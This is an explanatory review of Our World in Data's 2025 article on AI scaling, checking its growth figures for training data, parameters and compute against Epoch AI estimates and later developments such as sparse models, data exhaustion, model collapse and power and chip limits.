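# Our World in Data's 2025 article on scaling up AI, and how its figures have held up

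## What the article claims and where its numbers come from

Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on large global problems, released *Scaling up: how increasing inputs has made artificial intelligence more capable* on 20 January 2025. The short article is built around three charts and explains why AI has improved. Its author, Veronika Samborska, is a data scientist at Our World in Data. She has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and used to work in data journalism at the *Financial Times*, according to her Oxford Martin School staff profile, *Dr Veronika Samborska*.

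Samborska writes that for most of the field's history, many researchers thought capable AI would need a long series of scientific breakthroughs. Samborska argues that a lot of the recent improvement came from scaling, which means training AI models with more data, parameters and computation. The subtitle makes a stronger claim than the text, describing the path to advanced systems as "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". In the body, Samborska grants that scientific advances played a role but doesn't say how large it was.

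The article's charts plot only inputs, not what the models can do, so they cannot show how much scale improved the models. To connect larger inputs to better models, Samborska relies on research papers cited in the endnotes. Oddly, the endnote to the central claim cites the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was a new architecture rather than a larger version of an old one. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute that supplied the article's data, has tried to separate the effect of scale from other causes. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, which covers models up to May 2024, includes an estimate that scale accounted for about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models.

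### Data, parameters and compute

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. For language models, data is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most are weights on the connections between simple processing units, and a model's size is its number of parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. The totals are so large that the article gives them in petaFLOP, units of 10¹⁵ FLOP.

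Samborska's oldest example is Theseus, Claude Shannon's 1950 robotic mouse, which learned a maze by bumping into its walls. It learned from 40 data points and had 40 parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

For language models a rule of thumb ties the three inputs together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, derives the factor of six by counting operations. A model does roughly two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens count each time. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by six and by the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion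 tokens.

A developer who doubles both the parameters and the tokens therefore needs four times the compute. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and the calculation counts only those active parameters. A model with a record number of parameters therefore didn't necessarily take a record amount of compute to train.

### From a cloud of models to a growth rate

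Each point on the article's charts is one model from Epoch's database, plotted by its publication date and the size of the input. Epoch first assembled the data for *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a study of just over 120 models. By November 2026 the database held more than 3,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The charts show only "notable" models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria:

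- a state-of-the-art result, usually on a recognised benchmark
- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the most expensive run to date if that is higher
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The rules were different in Epoch's 2024 trend study, which set a lower citation threshold of 1,000 and had no cost criterion. The cost criterion probably steepens the line on the compute chart a little, because it selects models for having used a lot of compute, and few models cost a million dollars to train in the early 2010s. Epoch also prefers the largest version when a developer releases several sizes of one model. The charts therefore describe prominent and mostly large models, and the trend for typical AI models could be quite different.

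In June 2026 the whole database also had far fewer models from before 2010 (215) than from after (3,306). Samborska's figure for 1950 to 2010, a doubling of compute roughly every two years, is therefore based on far less evidence than the figures for later years.

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same amount, and a quantity that grows by a constant factor every year makes a straight line. Samborska fits a line to the models from 2010 onward, the period in which deep learning took off, and reads the growth rate from its slope. If the line climbs by *b* powers of ten a year, the input grows by a factor of 10^*b* a year and doubles every 3.6/*b* months. For example, a line that climbs 0.6 powers of ten a year means fourfold annual growth and a doubling time of six months. Conversely, a doubling time of *m* months means the input grows by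 a factor of 2^(12/*m*) a year.

| Input | Doubling time since 2010, as the article gives it | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 9 to 10 months | about 2.3 to 2.5 times |
| Parameters | about 1 year | about 2 times |
| Training compute | about 6 months | about 4 times |

As a rough check, the rule of thumb implies that if parameters double each year and data grow 2.3 to 2.5 times, compute should grow 4.6 to 5 times, a bit more than the 4 times in the table. The two need not agree exactly, since Epoch does not know the parameters, data and compute for every model, and many of the models do not process language. Rounding the annual rate also makes a large difference over fourteen years. Growth of 4 times a year comes to about 270 million times, while 4.4 times a year, the rate Epoch AI has since given for the period from 2010, comes to about a billion.

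Unlike the other two lines, the data line mixes units, counting tokens or words for language models, pictures for image models and timesteps for game-playing systems. According to the notes to a later version of the chart, Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), systems can be compared directly only within one domain. Some of the line's growth may reflect the field's move from counting pictures to counting tokens. Samborska's separate figure for large language models, whose datasets tripled each year, is easier to interpret.

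### Values that developers do not disclose

Many developers never publish how much compute they used. As of December 2026, Our World in Data's chart page *Notable AI models* listed five ways Epoch obtains a figure. Ideally, the developer reports it. Otherwise, Epoch prefers to count operations, if it knows the model's design and the amount of data. It can also work from the hardware, the cost of the training run, or the model's benchmark scores.

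Counting operations can be quite exact. The original Transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, including repeats. The rule of thumb gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into numbers. They hold about 62 million parameters, but the model looks values up in them, which takes almost no arithmetic.

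A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved in practice. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. Epoch used the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and assumed 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30 to 50%, so a wrong guess about it adds limited error, but a wrong guess about the number of chips or the length of the run can add much more.

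As a last resort, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. Epoch tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute affects scores, because that would be circular.

Every record carries a confidence label, which Epoch AI defines as a 90% range. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. This definition dates from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so it already applied when Samborska wrote the article, but the article's text includes no ranges.

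Errors in the individual estimates hardly affect the growth rates, because notable models from the same period differ by far more than the likely errors. For December 2019, for example, Epoch AI lists one small language model at 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's game-playing system OpenAI Five at 6.7 × 10²², about a million times more. The trend is a line fitted through widely scattered points, so random errors largely cancel out. Epoch's 2024 study put growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.1 times a year, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6. Errors in the same direction would not cancel out, and secrecy among the leading companies makes such errors more likely for recent models. Growth rates over short periods are also much less certain. For February 2022 to May 2024, the same study's range was 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

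Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the figure for a single record-holding model. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. The central figure is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. The article's record for compute, 50 billion petaFLOP (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP), matches Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. Even if that estimate were labeled "confident", its range would run from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

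Epoch also revises individual entries, sometimes by a lot. In the 2024 study, the compute estimates for two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were so high that they skewed the trend for the largest models, and Epoch left them out of its preferred fit. A later list from Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation system from the year before. That is far too low to skew the trend, so Epoch must have lowered its estimate after the study.

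### What the article does not predict

Samborska writes that as investment grows and hardware improves, "we might see significant improvements in what AI can do", possibly including unexpected abilities. She also reports that some researchers expect useful training data to run out within the next few decades. The article cites a 2022 Epoch analysis which found that chips' computing speed per dollar doubled roughly every 2.5 years.

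The article makes no dated forecast. The data line stops at October 2024, and Samborska does not estimate whether electricity or chip production could support further growth. Extending the compute line by five years gives a thousandfold increase, but Samborska does not make that projection. Epoch went further in its 2024 study, saying that growth of 4 to 5 times a year was likely to continue in the near future unless there were new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs.

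### The promised updates

What the article did promise was maintenance. Samborska wrote that Our World in Data would update the figures for compute, data and parameters every month. Archived chart pages make it possible to check, since each one gives the date on which the site last retrieved Epoch's data. (A separate "last updated" line reads 12 March 2025 on every copy and is no guide.)

Our World in Data has kept its AI charts reasonably up to date, though not always monthly. Updates were on schedule in the autumn of 2025, when *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), archived on 22 September, and *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), archived on 7 October, each had data from the day they were archived. Updates then lapsed, and a copy of the datapoints page from the afternoon of 10 December 2025 still used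 data retrieved on 9 October. A copy made seven minutes later had data from 10 December. In 2026, *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) was 41 days behind on 17 April, and the data chart was 50 days behind on 31 July. The Our World in Data page of 2 December 2026 used data retrieved on 26 November.

The December 2025 refresh also changed the definition of training data. The notes had described it as the number of examples provided to the model, but now describe it as the number of unique examples, with each counted once however often it is used in training. Anyone applying the rule of thumb to a data figure from the newer chart therefore also has to multiply by the number of passes through the data.

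By late November 2026, the address of the old data chart led to an Our World in Data chart that combines all three inputs, with a menu to switch between them. Readers can now colour the points by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch estimated it. The 2025 compute chart had only a remark that its figures came "with some uncertainty".

The article's text has not been kept up to date. A copy archived on 15 July 2026 still gives October 2024 as the latest data point, o1 as OpenAI's latest model, and 50 billion petaFLOP as the largest training run. Epoch AI now puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 500 billion petaFLOP.

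## Growth in training data and model size

The data series in Our World in Data's article runs from Shannon's mouse, with 40 data points, to language models trained on trillions of tokens. Samborska compares the training data of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with English Wikipedia. At three words for every four tokens, GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens come to about 9.75 trillion words. Wikipedia had about 4.6 billion words in September 2024, so GPT-4's training text was more than 2,000 times as long.

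The arithmetic is right, but the 13 trillion figure is uncertain because OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's dataset. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), a group mostly from Epoch, reached the same number indirectly in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*. They assumed that the developer had divided a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP efficiently between model size and data, which gives roughly 13 trillion tokens. With Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same method gives about 8 trillion, or some 1,300 Wikipedias.

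The article's figure for GPT-2, 4 billion tokens, is probably too low. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives about 9 billion for OpenWebText, an open replica of the web pages OpenAI used for GPT-2. With the higher figure, training data grew about 1,400-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly sixfold a year. That is still twice the threefold yearly growth the article gives for language models, probably because GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both leading models of their time, while the trend line is based on many lesser ones.

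### Parameters and sparse models

Samborska's example of a recent large model is GPT-3, which was more than four years old when the article came out. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at four bytes each.

The article gives the record as 1.6 trillion parameters, in "the QMoE model". This is misleading, because QMoE is a method for compressing models that have already been trained. In *QMoE*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) applied it to SwitchTransformer-c2048, a model Google researchers had described in 2021. They stored each parameter in about 0.8 bits instead of 16, which shrank the model from 3.2 terabytes to less than 160 gigabytes. The compression took less than a day on one graphics chip. The record therefore belonged to Google's model and was about four years old in January 2025.

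The Switch Transformer is also hard to compare with GPT-3, which is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. The Switch Transformer is a sparse model of a type called mixture-of-experts. Such a model has many parallel versions of some layers, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each such layer, and the router sends each token to two of them. About 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active on any one token.

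*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a sparse model still needs enough memory for all its parameters. Using Mixtral's total parameters instead of its active ones in the rule of thumb for training compute would give an estimate 3.6 times too high. The error would be far larger for the Switch Transformer, which has up to 2,048 experts in a layer. The article's parameter chart nonetheless plots dense and sparse models on the same axis.

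### Why data and model size grow together

Samborska explains that models with many parameters benefit from more varied data because it helps prevent overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and then does badly on new ones. A larger dataset also contains more patterns, and a model needs more parameters to capture them.

Overfitting is a real problem when data is scarce, but it isn't how developers of large language models have usually chosen a size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, all for less than one full pass through the data, so the models had little opportunity to memorise it. Data and size still had to grow together, because both draw on the same compute budget. One of the three methods in the study fits this formula to the final pretraining loss, the average error in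 predicting the next token:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants the researchers estimated. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with fixed compute, a developer who doubles the model's size must halve the data. At some point the harm from less data outweighs the benefit of a larger model.

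All three methods found that model size and training data should grow in nearly equal proportion as compute increases. The best model size grows with compute to the power 0.46 to 0.50, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both the model size and the training data. In practice, this became a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with a compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. Gopher's budget would therefore train a model with about 69 billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exactly this model, with 70 billion parameters, and called it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against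 Gopher's 60.0%, and took much less compute to run.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using most additional compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of different lengths, which made shorter runs look worse than they should have. Samborska cites both papers in one endnote as evidence that larger systems perform better, without mentioning that they disagree about how much to increase model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion training tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Some of the growth on the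 parameter chart before 2022 was therefore a poor use of compute.

The rule that parameters and data should grow equally fits the article's trends fairly well. If compute grows fourfold a year, each should double. In the article, parameters double and data grows slightly faster. There is less evidence for the rule at large scale, where Hoffmann's team had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also disputes the team's confidence intervals.

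Developers now routinely choose to exceed 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. That is almost 100 times the 20-token ratio, and the 70-billion version exceeds it about tenfold.

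Patel and Han write that frontier models exceed the ratio by up to 100 times, though they give no source for the number. They also give a second reason for using smaller models. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers, requires the model to generate a lot of text, and a smaller model needs less compute to do this.

### When the text could run out

This growth increases the demand for text. Samborska warns that useful training data could run out "within the next few decades", citing the 2024 version of the study by Villalobos and colleagues. But that study gives a much shorter time. It projects that, if trends continued, models would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, one to seven years after the article appeared, with 2028 as the median.

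They compared the supply of text with the demand for it. To estimate the supply, they started from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, and the average plain text per page, about 7,000 bytes. At four bytes per token, these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each quantity, they estimated 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

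They then made two adjustments. Much web text is useless for training, so they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, but repetition helps less each time, and the researchers assumed it could increase the effective supply at most fivefold. The two adjustments largely cancel out, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens at the projected crossing point.

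For the demand, they averaged two projections, one extending the historical growth of language-model datasets, 2.4 times a year, and the other applying the 20-to-1 rule to forecasts of training compute. As a rough check, growing from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion, a 27-fold increase, would take a little under four years at 2.4 times a year. The result isn't very sensitive to the size of the web, since doubling the stock of text would delay the shortage by less than ten months at that pace. If developers trained on five times the rule's number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier.

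Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the shortage with AI-generated text, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token, and they did not conclude that AI progress would stop in 2028. They were less hopeful about private messages and closed social media. Text from these sources might delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using it would raise serious privacy and legal problems.

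Later in 2024, Epoch AI published a broader estimate in a report on how far scaling could go by 2030. This one also counted images and video, which add about 400 trillion tokens at a central guess of 22 tokens per image or second of video. That is nearly as much as the text on the indexed web. After allowing for quality and repetition, Epoch estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be usable in 2030. The upper figure depends on generous assumptions, including 100 tokens per image and ten passes through the data. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language from video. The lower figure is no higher than the earlier study's effective stock of text alone, so the new estimate makes a shortage before 2030 less likely but does not rule it out. Epoch left out AI-generated data because the evidence on it was mixed.

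### Training on AI-generated text

Samborska cautions that training on machine-generated material could make models less accurate and more repetitive. The source is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation for each 64-token block of the collection, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The researchers trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

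They measured the damage by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. With none of the original text retained, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this model collapse. It begins with the loss of rare facts. If a fact appears about once in a million sentences, a million generated sentences may well omit it, and the next model then cannot learn it. Over many generations the text becomes narrower, and each model's errors pass to the next.

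In the same paper, however, performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the worst predictions of model collapse depend on the unrealistic assumption that new synthetic text replaces the old data. On the internet, it accumulates alongside what people have already written. They trained sequences of small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, from scratch on short children's stories. The error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. A larger dataset alone did not explain this, because models trained on equally large but purely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

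They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If synthetic data replaces real data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

This reply is convincing about collapse, but a model that avoids collapse can still be worse than it would have been with real data. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can be worse than one trained purely on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding fresh real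 data in each round, but a developer who has run out of real data can't do this.

In all of these experiments, the researchers fed the models' output back without checking it, so none closely resembles what AI companies do with synthetic data. A developer can run generated code against tests, or check a mathematical answer, and keep only what passes. Epoch AI thought this was a good reason to expect synthetic data to help in mathematics and programming, but was less sure about fields where checking is harder. In September 2026 Patel and Han wrote that the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but that its value for expanding a training corpus was still an open question.

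### Dataset and model sizes since 2025

The best recent figures come from companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, some of them synthetic, as *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports. That is 2.4 times Llama 3's total a year earlier, which happens to match the trend Villalobos and colleagues projected. One Qwen3 model has only 3.3 billion active parameters, so it saw nearly 11,000 tokens for each of them. (Hoffmann's rule is for dense models and is only a loose guide here.)

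The record for parameter count has also risen. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger one, V4-Pro, which equals the record in the article. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. According to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026), it was the largest open-weight model so far. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* gives a more exact total of 2.78 trillion, with about 104 billion active, and reports that Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion soon afterwards.

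| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training operations per token (6 × active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1,050 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 78 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 294 billion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 625 billion |

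Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does about 40% less computation per token. The largest known parameter count has grown much more slowly than the article's trend of doubling every year. At that rate, it would have risen from the Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion in 2021 to more than 50 trillion in 2026.

Neither count measures the quality of the data or the design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next model, which uses far fewer active parameters than V4-Pro but performs about as well in the company's own tests. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training data.

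A shortage of text may also limit sparse models more than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that, in experiments with up to 1 billion active parameters, sparse models overfit more when developers repeat data. If this holds at larger scales, the overfitting that Samborska describes will matter more as fresh text runs short, and developers will gain less from adding experts.

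Companies' disclosures are increasingly incomplete. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on, and Wallstreetcn notes that Moonshot did not publish the token count for Kimi K3. OpenAI published both numbers for GPT-3, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now publish neither for their flagship models. Patel and Han mention "hundreds of trillions of tokens" in passing in describing large-scale pretraining. If that is accurate, the biggest datasets are already close to the effective stock that Villalobos's team expected developers to exhaust around 2028, but outsiders can't check the figure.

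An estimate of training compute isn't enough to determine a model's parameter count or the size of its training data, because models that differ in both can use the same amount of compute, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. The article's recent data and parameter figures for the leading closed models are therefore even less certain than its compute figures.

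## Growth in training compute and what could stop it

Training compute has grown fastest of the three inputs. According to Our World in Data, it doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. Thirty doublings, or roughly billionfold growth, take 60 years at the earlier pace and 15 years at the later one.

Samborska compares the record training run, 50 billion petaFLOP, with the work of one Nvidia RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card. At full capacity the card would complete 1.1 million petaFLOP a year, so it would need about 45,455 years to match the run. The division is right, but five digits are too precise for an estimate that could be off by a factor of 3 or more. The card is also slow for the job, since 1.1 million petaFLOP a year is only about 35 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, performs about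 1,000 trillion a second and would need about 1,600 years.

Developers shorten training by running thousands of chips at once. Samborska writes that the most advanced models still need "hundreds of days" of computation on tens of thousands of machines. That estimate of the time was too high for the models of the time. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, using nearly as much compute as the record. Outsiders believe GPT-4 took about 100 days.

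The article's growth rates for parameters and data imply slightly faster growth in compute than the article reports. Besides rounding, sparse models probably account for some of the gap, because the parameter chart counts all their parameters but only the active ones add to the compute.

### Record training runs since the article

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the article's record-holder, in December 2023. The table extends the fourfold yearly trend from that date.

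| Date | Fourfold trend (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ |
| February 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| July 2025 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| December 2026 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The training compute record in the article was broken less than a month after publication. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch's database above 10²⁶ FLOP. It used about nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 was still slightly above the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about seven weeks on 200,000 chips, and cost $490 million.

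No larger run is publicly known, so the record is about a sixth of what the trend predicts for December 2026. Secrecy probably explains some of the shortfall. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a newsletter from May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Some outsiders guess that the largest models of 2026 took a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the size of the clusters that developers probably had. No developer has confirmed this figure, which would still be less than half of what the trend predicts.

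Most of xAI's competitors did not match its scale in 2025, partly by choice. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, very speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the big companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs.

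Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher headline rate than the article, with training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020 and doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch's rate covers only frontier language models (the five largest by training compute at any time), while the article's covers all notable models since 2010, so the difference does not show that growth has accelerated. There are also few recent estimates for closed models, so the fivefold rate mostly describes the years up to early 2025.

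The fivefold rate is consistent with its components. Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, which multiply to 5.2. An earlier calculation in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, multiplied 2.6-fold growth in spending by 1.35-fold growth in performance per dollar to get a lower rate of 3.5 times a year. Both calculations attribute most of the growth to spending.

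### How large a run could be possible by 2030

Epoch's 2024 report on how far scaling could go by 2030, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, came out five months before Samborska's article, which does not cite it. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and roughly where fourfold yearly growth would lead by 2030. The study estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow:

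| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 provides, so a newer chip can count as several. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. (Data, the fourth constraint in the study, had the widest range of all.)

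The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B. Its 16,000 chips needed about 1,700 watts each, including networking and cooling, or 27 MW in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected three changes to reduce the power needed:

- chips that do four times as much work per watt
- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the work per watt again
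- training runs three times as long

Together these give a factor of 24, and dividing 5,000 by 24 leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, and all its data centers used about 20 GW.

The third change spreads the same energy consumption over about seven months instead of 72 days. If runs still took 72 days, the same calculation would give 17 GW.

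Epoch's projections suggested that one company could get 6 GW for a training run. Epoch expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with other uses needing 60 GW and leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one run, it would have about 8 GW, spread over many sites. Time was a bigger obstacle than money. Epoch expected the power supply to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, but new transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

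Epoch calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's production, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. Epoch identified two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and high-bandwidth memory. It was right about both, at least for 2025, when they limited production more than the supply of processor dies did, according to a later entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

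Latency is the delay that arises because signals take time to travel between chips and some calculations can't start until others finish. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. Extra chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns per step.

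Epoch considered an extreme case in which an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connects the data centers. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each training step needs two circuits, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model could process more than 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Even at this distance, latency would allow a run 300 times larger than Epoch thought power and chips would support.

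### Data centers since 2024

Construction has gone quickly since then. The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX absorbed it). Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 for Colossus 1, the largest in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower doubling time of nine months for the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers.

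If Colossus 2 trained a single model for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total and more than the fourfold trend requires for December 2026. A lack of large enough sites therefore doesn't explain the apparent pause in record training runs. But SpaceXAI rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and a company that used a whole site for one run would have to give up other work there.

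Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that power at the largest site has doubled every ten months, growing more slowly than computing capacity. Together, the two trends imply that computing power per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, somewhat more than the 1.28 assumed in the 2024 study. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW in 2026. If power kept doubling every ten months from there, a single site would reach 5 GW, the top of the study's range for 2030, in early 2028.

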